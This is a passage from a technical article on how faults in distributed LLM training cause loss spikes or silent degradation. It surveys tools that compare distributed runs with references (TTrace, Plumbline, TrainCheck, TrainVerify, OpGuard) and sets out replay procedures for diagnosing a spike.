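Faults in resuming a run can be harder to notice. For another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the software did not restore the optimizer's step count when the optimizer state was in CPU memory. The resumed run's loss differed from an uninterrupted run's by up to 3.7 percent, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02 percent.

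Adam's bias corrections to m and v depend on the step count t and are close to 1 late in a run. If a checkpoint restores m and v but t restarts at 1, Adam divides m by 0.1 (for β1 = 0.9) and v by 1 − β2, which makes the first update 10·√(1 − β2) times its normal size. For β2 = 0.95, the first update is 2.2 times normal. For β2 = 0.999, it is about a third of normal, and later updates shrink to 15 percent before recovering to only 80 percent after 1,000 steps. Losing t can therefore cause a jolt or a long slowdown, depending on β2, which is unrelated to checkpointing.

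With bf16 and ZeRO stage 0, DeepSpeed neither saved nor loaded the optimizer state, so a resumed run lost Adam's step count and both running averages (DeepSpeed's *fix checkpointing/loading of z0+bf16*). Without that state, Adam's first update after restarting moves every parameter by the full learning rate. When gradients are mostly noise and β1 = 0.9, typical updates are about 23 percent of that size.

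This bug could mislead a team that uses rollbacks to investigate a spike and is unaware of it. A rollback would erase m and v instead of restoring them, which could cause a new spike after the restart or stop an old one that came from a stale v.

### Defaults from smaller models

Some failures occur without any bug in the code. Megatron-LM sets the standard deviation of the initial weights to 0.02 by default. Bekman and Foreman write that the 104-billion-parameter runs before BLOOM could not get past the first few thousand steps until the team realized this value was far too large for the model.

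Multiplying a vector of independent entries by a matrix with n inputs changes the entries' typical size by a factor of σ·√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the weights. With σ = 0.02, the factor is 0.55 for a model 768 entries wide, but 2.4 at BLOOM's width of 14,336, so each multiplication enlarges its input. The BLOOM team switched to a rule from an earlier 530-billion-parameter model, σ = √(1/(3n)), which gives σ = 0.00482 at BLOOM's width and keeps the factor at 0.58 for any width.

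*Lessons learned*, the notes of the BigScience project that trained BLOOM, gives a slightly different rule, √(0.4/n), but both rules give values about a quarter of the default. Takase and colleagues used 0.0132 for their 1.7-billion-parameter model, which matches the √(0.4/n) rule, and still saw spikes until they enlarged the embeddings.

Bekman and Foreman consider the initialization one of the crucial reasons why BLOOM trained stably, which adds it to the list of changes that includes bf16, cleaner data and the extra normalization layer. The BigScience notes also describe an attempt with half the learning rate. It helped, but the run still had a huge spike at step 11,500 and took about 2,000 steps to recover.

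A default is hard to suspect because it may not appear in the user's script. The log doesn't show that 0.02 was chosen for a model of another size. A setting can also be applied to the wrong parameters. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues cite BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, whose training mistakenly applied weight decay to all parameters.

### Faults that destabilize and faults that degrade

Most of these faults would not cause a loss spike. With the wrong embedding mask, the drifting copies in BLOOM, the frozen bf16 weights or the transposed matrices, the loss still falls smoothly but the model ends up worse. Wen and colleagues found at least 16 silent problems in runs that had passed their stability tests.

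Faults that destabilize a run tend to produce errors that vary from step to step or are too large for training to compensate for. For example, DeepSpeed's ZeRO stage 3 had a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. A GPU runs its work in several queues, called streams, and a program must state when work in one stream has to wait for another. DeepSpeed waited only for the default stream before it collected a gradient. If the GPU was computing that gradient in another stream, DeepSpeed could read the memory before the result was there.

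*fix(zero3): use current_stream() instead of default_stream() for gradient reduce-scatter sync* (michaelroyzen, 2026), a code change from a DeepSpeed user, reports that a bug that appeared with PyTorch 2.10 produced more than 150,000 NaN values in 55 layers of a 4-billion-parameter model after a single step. The affected ranks and layers changed from run to run. With the fix, no NaNs appeared and the gradient norm stayed between 0.08 and 0.27, though the test covered only a few steps. The old code, which synchronized on the default stream, had worked on older software because the gradients happened to be in that stream.

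NaNs in random places look a lot like one or more hardware faults. Memory that hasn't been fully written can also hold ordinary numbers instead of NaNs. The gradient would then be wrong but finite, which could cause a spike that does not repeat when the team replays the step.

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a race condition that was much harder to find. ByteDance was training a vision-language model on about a thousand GPUs when a gradient-norm alarm went off after more than 3,000 steps. Engineers spent five days repeating runs, switching options and exchanging kernels without finding the cause. The race was in a kernel that computes the embedding's gradient, and it corrupted a few rows on one GPU when certain rare patterns of tokens occurred.

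The run first diverged from a correct one at step 3,081, where the loss differed by 0.00001 and the gradient norm by 0.0000016. The next forward pass read the damaged rows, and tensor parallelism spread the error to the other ranks. By the time the loss curves had visibly separated, an engineer inspecting the GPUs would have found wrong values on most of them.

This bug had features of three of the four families of cause. It was a software fault, it depended on the data, and it affected a single GPU, as a bad chip would. Skipping the batch that triggered it would have worked for a while.

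The two kinds of fault are not strictly separate, because an error that Adam hides can become disruptive after a restart, as with the factor of 8. The size of the disruption also depends on β2, the learning rate and how close the run already is to its stability limit.

### Shared code spreads fixes as well as bugs

These faults do not show that a team should write its own training software. In Jiang, Zhou and colleagues' collection of 88 silent errors, user code and frameworks each caused 32 percent. One user's training loop never reset the gradients, the same mistake as in DeepSpeed's ZeRO stage 0 code. Another user created the optimizer before transforming the model, so the optimizer updated the wrong parameters.

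A popular framework also has many more people looking for its bugs than a private code base, where only the team that works on it can notice them. Hugging Face shipped its first correction of the loss average in less than 24 hours, and DeepSpeed's maintainers merged the fix for the stream bug within about a day of discussing it. Every user who upgrades gets these fixes. Of the 61 problems that Wen and colleagues found, 42 now have a fix or a report in the original projects, and the team was the first to raise eight of them.

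Large companies with their own software also encounter framework faults. ByteDance uses Megatron, DeepSpeed and PyTorch alongside an internal system, and the cases in *OpGuard* include errors in the code that routes tokens to experts and a mismatch in loss masking between Megatron and FSDP, PyTorch's counterpart to ZeRO. Comparing two independent implementations can expose such a mismatch, but someone still has to work out which one is right.

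Keeping a private copy of a shared framework requires repeated testing. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) describes maintaining a version of torchtitan, a PyTorch training framework, modified for Intel GPUs, and merging changes from the original project 46 times in seven weeks. Any merge could shift the random numbers, so after each one the team ran 50 deterministic steps and required the loss, gradient norm and peak memory to match the previous results exactly. If they did not, the engineers searched for the change responsible before using the new version.

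## Tests that compare a distributed run with a trusted reference

Argonne's 50-step test shows whether a software update changed the results, but not whether the old results were right. The frameworks' own tests often have the same weakness. According to Wen and colleagues, Megatron-LM's tests compare short runs of its own model configurations with reference runs, and NVIDIA's Megatron Bridge requires a resumed run to stay within 1 percent of an uninterrupted one. That limit is fifty times the largest difference between repeated runs of GLM-5.3-Flash, so the test would miss a resume fault that shifted the loss by half a percent.

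To check whether a computation is correct, an engineer needs a reference result that the suspect code did not produce. Since 2025, several groups have built tools that make this comparison, and most run before a long job starts. Because of rounding, even a correct distributed run rarely matches a single-device run bit for bit, and the tools handle this in different ways.

### One training step on many GPUs and on one

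TTrace, built by Jiang, Fu and colleagues, runs one training step on several GPUs and the same step on a single device. It then compares the activations, gradients and updated parameters from the two runs. The team published a later version at NeurIPS 2026 under the name nnTrace.

The ranks hold only pieces of each tensor, so TTrace has to merge them before comparing the run with the reference. The user specifies which dimension each kind of parallelism splits, and TTrace works out which slice belongs to which rank. While merging, it checks that the slices leave no gaps and do not overlap. It also reports when ranks hold different copies of a value they should share. Without ZeRO, for example, every data-parallel rank should hold the same gradient before the optimizer acts, so this check can catch a missing all-reduce before the comparison.

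Both runs also need identical inputs. TTrace uses each tensor's name to seed the random-number generator and generates the complete tensor in both runs, and each rank then keeps its slice. Recording the values takes fewer than ten lines of changes to the user's code.

The hard part is deciding how large a difference is too large. TTrace runs the reference a second time with its input X changed by a tiny random amount ΔX, about the size of a bf16 rounding error, and measures how far the result moves at each layer:

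```
expected gap at layer L = ‖F_L(X + ΔX) − F_L(X)‖
observed gap at layer L = ‖H_L(X) − F_L(X)‖
```

Here F_L and H_L are the outputs of the reference and the distributed run after L layers. If the observed gap between them is far larger than the gap expected from rounding, the distributed code probably has a bug.

This works only if the layers don't amplify small errors much. Jiang, Fu and colleagues prove that a freshly initialized Transformer layer is very unlikely to enlarge a small error by more than a factor slightly above 1. Rounding errors in the activations then grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The bound for gradients is weaker because it is multiplied by a constant C for every layer the gradient passes through. Over 128 layers, the bound allows the error to grow 3.6-fold if C = 1.01, but about 200,000-fold if C = 1.1, which would make the bound useless.

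The measurements are more reassuring than the bound. In models of up to 128 layers, rounding errors stayed within a small multiple of bf16's precision, while the two bugs the team plotted caused errors around 100 times that precision. Errors in an FP8 model did not blow up, although the team tried only one of several FP8 recipes. The proof covers only newly initialized weights. A checkpoint from the middle of an unstable run may amplify rounding more, so an engineer testing one should measure the gap that rounding alone causes on that checkpoint.

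TTrace locates a bug by overwriting each module's input with the same generated tensor in both runs. An error in one module then cannot reach the next, so only the faulty module still differs from the reference. Ma and colleagues used the same approach to separate the errors of defective chips.

TTrace caught all 11 known bugs recreated from old versions of Megatron-LM and Transformer Engine. It found three more when run on the newest releases with different combinations of parallelism. NVIDIA confirmed all three and has fixed two. TTrace found a wrong embedding mask in 54 seconds, whereas the error took 6 hours and 40 minutes of training to show up in the loss curves. Someone comparing loss curves would still have to find the faulty layer.

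Detecting all 11 known bugs is limited evidence, because engineers had already noticed them by other means and they all appeared in models small enough for one GPU. The three new bugs are better evidence because NVIDIA's own testing had missed them.

### Checks on every stage of a run

TTrace covers the training step, but errors can also enter through the data, the checkpoints or the installed libraries. Wen and colleagues built Plumbline to test all of these when a new model comes out. It has three levels:

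- **Lifecycle checks** cover the parts around the forward and backward pass, such as library versions, collective operations, data preparation, checkpoints and the optimizer's update. Most of these have a single correct answer, so the results must match it exactly.
- **The step check** trains one step under each setting that the framework officially supports for the model, and compares the gradients with a reference.
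- **Convergence checks** run the published recipe and then train for 100 steps on each of three kinds of text, to see whether training is stable.

Several of the lifecycle checks are designed to expose silent errors. Before loading a checkpoint, Plumbline fills every parameter with NaN, so any parameter the loading code skips stays NaN. To test the export code, it trains one step at a learning rate of zero and checks that the exported weights equal the originals bit for bit. The optimizer check also corrupts a copy of its own input and passes only if it detects the corruption.

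The reference for the step check is the model's own code from its release, running in fp32 on a CPU, with one document at a time. It therefore shares no GPU kernel or parallel layout with the framework. To keep the test small, Plumbline uses only the first layers of the model, with their real weights, and enough of them to include every type of layer. For each group of weights, such as attention or the experts, it computes the relative error s of the gradient g:

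```
s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖
fail if s > 4 · max(F1, F2)
```

F1 is the value of s between two runs of the same unchanged recipe, which measures random variation. F2 is the value of s between the reference in bf16 and in fp32, which measures the effect of precision. For example, if F1 is 0.002 and F2 is 0.01, the limit is 0.04.

The relative error s can stay small when a fault affects only a small part of a group. If every gradient in the group is eight times too large, s is 7 and the run fails the check by a wide margin. But if the fault affects only weights that contribute 0.5 percent of the group's gradient norm, s is 0.035, which is under the limit in this example. Smaller groups would reduce this problem.

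Wen and colleagues tested the factor of 4 on three models and three frameworks. Unchanged recipes without known defects had errors of at most 3.44 times the larger noise level, and steps that failed because of a known defect had errors of at least 4.35 times that level. The gap is narrow, and the second figure includes only defects that failed the check, so it does not show how many smaller defects passed.

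In September and October 2026, the team used Plumbline on five mixture-of-experts models and three frameworks (AutoModel, Megatron-SWIFT and Miles). The table shows which part of the scan first found each of the 61 problems.

| Part of the scan | Problems found first | Silent problems among them |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle checks | 26 | 23 |
| Step check | 10 | 6 |
| Reading the framework's code | 4 | 2 |
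| Convergence checks | 21 | 1 |

The convergence checks found a third of the problems but only one of the 32 silent ones, and at least 16 silent problems were in runs that had passed the checks. A stable loss over 100 steps is therefore weak evidence that the software is correct. Text preparation caused 11 of the 32 silent problems, more than any other source. In GLM-5.3-Flash, for instance, the loss mask left out the token that ends a reply, so the model did not learn when to stop.

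Nine problems appeared only at particular sequence lengths, and the convergence checks found each of them first. Some stopped the run, and others made the loss NaN or left parameters without gradients. An engineer who saw a NaN only on certain batches would probably suspect bad data, although the text could be ordinary but too long or too short for the code.

Of the 61 causes, 27 were in the software underneath the framework, mostly in Megatron-LM or in the code that adapts new models to it. A team can therefore be affected by a Megatron-LM bug without calling Megatron-LM directly.

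Wen and colleagues also use the checks to trace failures. When an eight-node run of DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran out of memory, one check reproduced the error on a single node in about three minutes, which showed that the long rows of text had caused it, not the number of nodes. Of the 61 diagnoses, 50 reached the relevant code. A coding agent chooses and runs the checks, but the pass rules are fixed in advance, and a person approves the plan and confirms each problem.

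These totals cover fine-tuning of released models on one to 16 nodes. Pre-training from scratch uses far more GPUs and has no released weights to compare with, so the mix of problems could be quite different.

### Rules learned from healthy runs

TrainCheck, by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, records what happens in training programs that work correctly, such as the official PyTorch and Megatron-DeepSpeed examples, and searches the records for rules that always hold. It then checks a new job against these rules while the job runs, so it does not need a second run of the same model. Typical rules are that copies of a weight must stay equal, that an optimizer step must change the parameters, and that certain functions must run in a certain order.

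Most such rules hold only under some condition. Under tensor parallelism, for example, weights on different ranks usually differ, and only about one comparison in 39 found equal weights in the example runs. A method that looked for statistical regularities would drop the rule, but TrainCheck looks for what the equal cases have in common. Here it found a label that Megatron puts on layers it doesn't split, so the rule became that weights with this label must be equal on all tensor-parallel ranks.

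That rule catches BLOOM's drifting layer-normalization weights. In a small reproduction, the alarm came in the third training step, right after gradient clipping first took effect. TrainCheck had learned the rule from a run on only two GPUs.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues recreated 20 silent errors, 14 of which were not in their earlier collection of 88. TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one step of the fault. Alarms based on the loss and similar measurements caught two, and tools that check tensor shapes caught one. TrainCheck's reports identified the exact cause in 10 of the 18 cases and a place close to it in the other eight. It missed a trainer that stopped too early because it had miscounted the total steps, and a bug confined to the function that saves checkpoints. TrainCheck also helped find six previously unknown bugs, five in DeepSpeed and one in Hugging Face's Accelerate library.

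TrainCheck's false alarm rate stayed below 2 percent when it learned its rules from five or six similar programs. But when the team applied rules from one unrelated example to a user's broken job, only 52 of the 100 alarms were real. Many of the others were raised because the model never used ReLU, a common function that it did not need. Engineers can easily dismiss such alarms, but they still have to read them.

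TrainCheck's coverage depends on the examples it learns rules from. With rules from two earlier runs of the same program under different settings, it caught 91 percent of the errors it was able to detect. With rules from five randomly chosen tutorials, it caught 76 percent. One missed error was in DeepSpeed's mixture-of-experts code, which only one of the 15 available DeepSpeed tutorials used. New features seem most likely to have bugs, and they have the fewest healthy examples to learn from.

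Another weakness is that TrainCheck stores only a hash of each tensor, a short code computed from its values. Comparing two hashes shows whether the tensors are identical, but not how much they differ. That is enough for checking copies, which have to match exactly. But the gradient that was eight times too large in DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the same wrong value on all eight ranks, so a check that the copies are equal would have passed.

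On realistic workloads, TrainCheck usually slowed training by less than 2 percent when checking 100 rules. It works only on Python code and interferes with PyTorch's compiler, so it can't check operations inside fast kernels such as FlashAttention.

### Proofs that the parallel plan is correct

Numerical comparisons cover only the inputs tested. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) notes that such tests give empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee. Two other systems try to provide that guarantee.

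In *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) used commit logs and issue pages to count bugs specific to parallelization, finding 26 in Megatron-LM, 28 in DeepSpeed and 25 in nnScaler, a training framework from Microsoft researchers.

Their method compares two descriptions of a training step. One is the model f as a single device would compute it. The other is the execution plan g, which lists every calculation and every transfer between GPUs. The plan is correct if

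```
g(x) = f(x)   for every input x
```

Suppose two GPUs each compute part of a gradient, r₁ and r₂, and an all-reduce should give both GPUs the sum r₁ + r₂. If a wrong setting makes the code skip the all-reduce, the first GPU keeps r₁. TrainVerify writes the expected and actual results as symbolic formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that searches for values that make two formulas differ. Here, any nonzero r₂ makes them differ, so Z3 returns a counterexample. If the plan is correct, no counterexample exists. The formulas use exact arithmetic, so TrainVerify doesn't need a tolerance for rounding.

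Formulas for billions of parameters would be far too large for Z3, so TrainVerify splits the plan into stages, proves each one separately and links the proofs. It also shrinks the tensors. Each entry of a matrix product uses the same formula, and the positions it reads from shift by equal steps from one entry to the next. If both versions read the same positions for the first two entries in each direction, they therefore read the same positions everywhere. Lu and colleagues prove that agreement on suitably small tensors carries over to full-sized ones.

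With these shortcuts, TrainVerify took 8 hours on one CPU server to verify a plan for Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs, and 9 hours for a DeepSeek-V3 plan on 2,048 GPUs. An earlier version of the paper reported up to 47 hours, which is still short compared with a training run of several weeks. The team also recreated 14 real bugs from the three frameworks in plans for Llama 3 8B, and TrainVerify found each one in less than a minute.

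The guarantee covers only the plan, not the software that carries it out. It excludes number formats and faults in kernels, NCCL and memory management. The fp16 attention code that overflows would pass because it is correct in exact arithmetic, and so would a correct plan whose updates are too small for bf16. Some of the training code is also outside the plan that nnScaler generates. The team added its own equivalent of the gradient-norm calculation and reduced the optimizer to a simple local update, so the proof gives little assurance about a real Adam implementation.

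The main obstacle for users of off-the-shelf frameworks is that TrainVerify works with nnScaler. Megatron-LM doesn't produce a complete plan of this kind, and Lu and colleagues think supporting it would require extra tools to extract one and notes on how each tensor was split. TrainVerify currently supports only ZeRO stage 1.

*It Takes Two to Entangle* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Entangle, a system that checks whether the original model's outputs can be rebuilt from those of the distributed version. It repeatedly replaces expressions with equal ones until the two versions match. For example, multiplying a matrix A by a matrix with halves B₁ and B₂ gives A·B₁ next to A·B₂, so two GPUs can each compute one half of the result. Entangle handled GPT and Llama 3 models, and its output helps locate bugs. At ByteDance, the team found several bugs in the distributed version of a recent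 model architecture.

Rewriting can use only the equalities in the system's rule set. If a correct program relies on one that is missing, the proof fails even though there is no bug. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* describes a system that discovers missing rules during the proof. That system compares implementations of the same model in different frameworks, which neither TrainVerify nor Entangle was built to do.

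### Comparing two runs bit by bit

OpGuard, by Zhou and colleagues, uses another training run as the reference. It fingerprints the results of each operation and finds the longest stretch from the start in which the two runs agree bit for bit. Engineers then begin their search at the first operation that differs.

Bit-level comparison needs no tolerance, so it can detect differences too small to distinguish from ordinary rounding noise, such as the first ones caused by ByteDance's race condition. However, the two runs must round in the same way. A harmless change in the order of additions could also produce a first mismatch, so Zhou and colleagues control such differences before they compare the runs.

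A mismatch shows that two runs differ, but someone still has to decide which of them is right. If both contain the same mistake, their bits match and OpGuard reports no mismatch.

### A missing reference or a shared mistake

Every method in this section depends to some degree on having a good reference. Wen and colleagues could not run the step check on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash because no Hugging Face version of the model existed yet. The model's inference code could serve as a substitute, but it covers only the forward pass. Plumbline can also compare each setting with the framework's standard recipe, but both use the same code for the new layers, so the team records the result without counting it as a pass or a fail.

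A team that designs its own architecture has no official release to compare with, and the people who wrote the distributed version probably also wrote the reference. If they misunderstood the design, both versions will contain the same mistake.

A model can also be too large for a reference run. TTrace needs a model that fits on one device. For larger models, Jiang, Fu and colleagues suggest running the reference partly in CPU memory, which is slow, or using only forms of parallelism that have already been checked. TrainVerify avoids the problem because it never runs the model. But it gets its descriptions of both the model and the distributed plan from nnScaler, so if nnScaler misreads the user's model, the plan could exactly match the wrong model.

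Running the reference on different hardware doesn't guarantee an independent check. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which comparing CPU and GPU results missed 30 of the 31 silent bugs that a testing tool called TransFuzz had found. Trusted references also have bugs. Several of the 20 errors that Jiang, Zhou and colleagues recreated came from Hugging Face's Transformers library, which supplies Plumbline's references for the step check.

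### Faults that need many steps or unusual settings

The race condition at ByteDance first changed the results at step 3,081 of a run on about a thousand GPUs, after roughly 3 million GPU-steps. If the fault was equally likely on any GPU at any step, a one-step test on eight GPUs would have had about one chance in 400,000 of catching it, and a 100-step test on 64 GPUs about one in 500. The real odds also depended on rare patterns in the text, so a test on generated inputs might never have triggered the fault.

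Combinations of settings cause a similar problem. Ten options that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations, and nobody tests them all. Plumbline mostly changes one setting at a time and tries only a few combinations. One of the three new bugs that TTrace found gave wrong gradients for layer normalization when tensor and context parallelism were both on. A scan that varies one setting at a time would find such a bug only if the recipe already used one of the two.

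Scale is the only limit that proofs handle well, since TrainVerify can check the plan for 8,192 GPUs without using any of them. It can't find a fault that depends on timing, because the plan doesn't include timing. TrainCheck runs alongside the job and can catch a fault whenever it occurs, but only if the fault breaks one of its rules.

### Correct code with an unstable recipe

None of these methods can rule out optimizer instability. If Adam's second moment has decayed so far that the next update is much too large, a single GPU with the same weights, data and optimizer state would compute the same update, and TTrace would report a match. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues explicitly exclude problems caused by poorly chosen hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and TrainCheck's hashes could not reveal them anyway.

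Plumbline's 100-step runs test for instability, but they are too short to catch the kinds that develop slowly. For example, Adam's second moment can decay for thousands of steps before the loss spikes.

A failed check can also mislead. At least half of the silent problems that Plumbline found were in runs that trained stably, so an engineer who searches the software after a loss spike may well find a real bug unrelated to the spike. The engineer still has to show that the bug was active in the steps before the spike and that its error was large enough to cause the spike.

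## Finding the cause of a spike in a running job

To find the cause of a spike, engineers need records of the steps before it and a way to rerun those steps with one thing changed. A training job overwrites its gradients and activations at every step, so it must already be recording them when the loss jumps.

### What to record

The loss and the global gradient norm combine data from the whole model and every GPU, so they rarely show where a problem began. Past runs and experiments suggest what else to record.

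| Record | What it can show | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm of each layer | The layer where abnormal gradients start | GLM-130B's usually came from the embedding |
| Size of the weight updates | An oversized step before the gradients react | Marin's update norm spiked before its gradient norm |
| Largest attention logit in each layer | Runaway attention scores | Wortsman and colleagues' runs diverged if it passed 10,000 by step 2,000 |
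| Ratio of gradient to √v in each layer | An Adam second moment that has decayed too far | Bai and colleagues' spikes |
| Identity of the text each rank received | Whether spikes follow particular text | The OLMo team's repeated n-grams |
| Loss and gradient norm on each rank | Whether the trouble began on one GPU | ByteDance's race condition in the embedding kernel |
| Machines and software versions in use | A change shortly before the spike | OPT-175B swapped machines and upgraded Megatron mid-run |

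A complete trace of the job would be too large to keep. *Flare* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on diagnosing training problems at the Chinese company Ant Group, reports that PyTorch's built-in profiler wrote 5.5 GB of timing data per step for a 70-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs. Saving only selected numbers takes far less space. Ten 32-bit numbers for each of 80 layers on each of 1,024 GPUs come to 3.3 MB per step, so the last 10,000 steps, enough to cover the slow decay of v that can precede a spike, would fit in 33 GB.

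Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning*, propose three measures of how much data-parallel workers disagree. They compute them from each worker's loss and gradient before the all-reduce:

```
D_loss = √( (1/N) · Σ (loss_i − mean loss)² )
D_grad = √( (1/N) · Σ (‖g_i‖ − mean norm)² )
C_dir  = average of cos(g_i, g_j) over all pairs of workers
```

N is the number of workers. D_loss and D_grad are standard deviations, and C_dir is close to 1 when the gradients point the same way. If the loss on one of 64 workers jumps from 2 to 10 while the others stay at 2, the average barely changes, but D_loss goes from 0 to about 1.

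Computing C_dir directly would mean exchanging every worker's full gradient. If the workers' gradients have similar lengths, an engineer can estimate it from norms alone, using the identity

```
‖g_1 + … + g_N‖² = Σ ‖g_i‖² + 2 · Σ_(i<j) g_i · g_j
```

Suppose eight workers each have a gradient of norm 1, and the averaged gradient has norm 0.5. The sum then has norm 4, so 16 = 8 + 56 · C_dir, and C_dir is about 0.14.

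Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on eight AI chips three times: with matching random seeds and shuffling on all workers, with a different seed on one worker, and with a different seed on every worker. The spread of losses and gradient norms across workers grew as more workers had different seeds. This is weak evidence that measuring the spread helps with spikes, because the experiment included no faulty chip, framework bug or spike. Workers' values also differ in healthy runs because the workers read different text, so a high spread is meaningful only when compared with the same run's history.

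Ranks can also make different decisions about the same step. Kempner Institute's *Debug training regressions* gives the example of one rank that skips a step because of a NaN while the others apply the update, so its copy of the model no longer matches theirs. The log should therefore include each rank's decision to skip or clip, because an average across ranks would hide the difference.

### What a replay has to hold fixed

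A replay loads a checkpoint and repeats the steps that followed it. Everything that affects the numbers must match the original run.

Random numbers are the easiest part of a replay to reproduce. Some models use dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, so each rank has to restore its random-number generator state before the replay.

Some kernels are harder to replay because they are nondeterministic. PyTorch has a mode that requires deterministic versions, which can be slower. If a job normally runs without this mode, turning it on for the replay can remove the fault. For example, a race condition in a fast kernel will not show up if the replay uses a different kernel.

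The data order can change unnoticed when a job resumes on a different number of GPUs. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes training a 1-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs, saving a checkpoint at step 150, and resuming on 8, 32 and 64 GPUs. With a standard data loader, each resumed run read a different sequence of text and had its own loss curve. With Zephon, a loader that keeps the global batch the same regardless of the number of GPUs, the loss curves overlapped and a hash of every batch matched the original run.

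The choice of loader also affected the finished models. After training from scratch on 20 billion tokens with 8 to 64 GPUs, models that used the standard loader differed by up to 0.82 points on one group of benchmarks, compared with 0.05 points for Zephon.

Replaying a spike on fewer GPUs with a standard loader changes the training text as well as the hardware. If the spike disappears, either change could be the reason. Zephon keeps the text the same as long as the data recipe doesn't change, but round-off differences between GPU layouts remain.

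Before testing anything else, engineers should replay some healthy steps and compare the results with the log. If they match bit for bit, the replay is faithful. Otherwise, either the job is nondeterministic or the checkpoint is incomplete, as with the DeepSpeed bug that lost the optimizer state.

### One spike, test by test

Suppose the loss of a run on 1,024 GPUs jumps from about 1.6 to 4.8 at step 50,012. The latest checkpoint is from step 50,000. The engineers stop the job, protect that checkpoint and the logs from automatic deletion, and save the current state so they can later check which weights differ from those of a replay.

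The replay starts at step 50,000. The update that raised the loss happened at step 50,011 or earlier, so replaying only step 50,012 would start from already damaged weights.

The table assumes that the replay of healthy steps matched the log exactly.

| Replay from step 50,000 | Result | Largely ruled out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same batches, same GPUs | No spike | Optimizer, data or a deterministic bug acting alone | One-off hardware error, race condition |
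| Same batches, same GPUs | Same spike, bit for bit | One-off error after step 50,000 | Everything else, including a chip defect that reacts to this input |
| Same batches, other GPUs | No spike | Optimizer, data or a deterministic bug acting alone | Defective GPU, or a race that depends on the machine |
| Same batches, other GPUs | Same spike, bit for bit | Hardware error after step 50,000 | Optimizer, data, software, state damaged earlier |
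| Other parallel layout | First gradients differ by more than rounding | Rounding as the source of the difference | Bug in either layout |
| Other parallel layout | No spike, but first gradients agree | Very little | State so unstable that rounding decides, or a bug that acts later |
| Other parallel layout | Spike, and gradients agree | Most bugs specific to the first layout | Optimizer, data, shared code, state damaged earlier |
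| Reference implementation | Gradients differ by more than rounding | Rounding as the source of the difference | Bug in the framework or in the reference |
| Reference implementation | Gradients agree | Most software faults in the steps compared | Optimizer, data, state damaged earlier |
| Other batches | Spike | This text as the only cause | Optimizer, software, state damaged earlier |
| Other batches | No spike | Very little | Bad text, or a state that only some text destabilizes |

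The reference implementation can be another framework. MindSpore's *Comparing the Model Precision with that of Megatron-LM* describes how to do this on two kinds of chip. The engineer builds equivalent models in the two frameworks, feeds both the same input, and compares their outputs, losses and gradients.

Engineers can test two of the ambiguous outcomes further. If the spike repeats on every GPU, a hardware error before step 50,000 may have damaged the checkpoint. The engineers can replay from an older checkpoint, say step 45,000, on different GPUs and compare the weights at step 50,000 with the saved ones. If the bits are identical, earlier damage from a chip or a race condition is unlikely. If only the original batch causes the spike, they can run that batch from an older checkpoint. If it causes a spike again, the text in the batch is the more likely cause.

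Suppose the spike repeats bit for bit on the original GPUs and on others. It also appears with a different number of tensor-parallel ranks, and the gradients agree with the reference. The engineers then replace the text after step 50,000 with ten other selections, and the spike appears with seven of them. This points to the state of the model. The log shows a possible cause, which is that √v in one attention layer has shrunk by 0.05 percent per step since step 46,000, to 14 percent of its earlier value.

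The engineers can test this by putting that layer's old v back into the checkpoint and replaying the steps with nothing else changed. If the spike disappears, it depended on the low v. They still have to compare the layer's gradient with the reference at an earlier checkpoint to check whether a bug had removed it.

These tests use much more compute than a rollback. If loading a job on 1,024 GPUs takes 16 minutes and a step takes 20 seconds, each replay of 12 steps occupies the cluster for 20 minutes. Replaying once on the same GPUs, once on other GPUs, once with another layout and once with another batch would use about 1,400 GPU-hours. A nondeterministic job may need five replays of each test, or about 6,800 GPU-hours. Replaying 5,000 steps to check the checkpoint would take another 28 hours on all 1,024 GPUs.

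### Megatron-LM's rerun check

Megatron-LM can carry out the hardware part of this procedure by itself. NVIDIA's *core.rerun_state_machine*, the documentation for the feature, describes this sequence:

1. The training code passes a result, such as the loss, to a validation function, which rejects it if it is NaN or unexpectedly large.
2. After a rejection, the software rewinds the data, restores the random state and repeats the forward and backward pass on the same GPUs. The optimizer has not yet changed the weights.
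3. If the new result differs, the software reports a transient error.
4. If the new result is the same, the software saves a checkpoint and exits, so that the step can run again on a different GPU.
5. If the result differs there, the software reports a persistent error. If it is still the same, the verdict is "correct result".

"Correct result" means only that the result was the expected one for the given input. Suppose a defective GPU corrupts part of a gradient at step 50,011, but not enough to trigger an alarm. The optimizer applies the gradient, and the loss at step 50,012 is 4.8. Rerunning step 50,012 gives 4.8 on the same GPU or any other, so the software reports a correct result even though the hardware caused the spike. NVIDIA acknowledges that the check reruns only the current step and plans to extend it to several steps. Validating the gradients as well as the loss would catch the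 error before the optimizer applies it, but only if the error is large enough to stand out.

The diagnosis also depends on a tolerance, which is zero by default. In a nondeterministic job, two healthy passes can differ in the last few bits. With zero tolerance, the software would report this difference as a transient error, and engineers would look for a hardware fault that does not exist. NVIDIA's example for such jobs allows a difference of 0.1 percent. Even then, a race condition can look like a transient hardware error, because both give a different result on the second attempt.

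The test for large values compares each loss with the maximum of a sample, by default 100 values. With the factor of 10 in NVIDIA's example, if the sampled losses peak at 1.7, the test raises an alarm only when a loss exceeds 17, which is higher than the loss of an untrained model. It would miss the jump from 1.6 to 4.8 but catch the jump from 0.9 to 18 in *K2-Horizon*. If the sample came from the first steps of training, when the loss is near 11, the threshold would be about 110.

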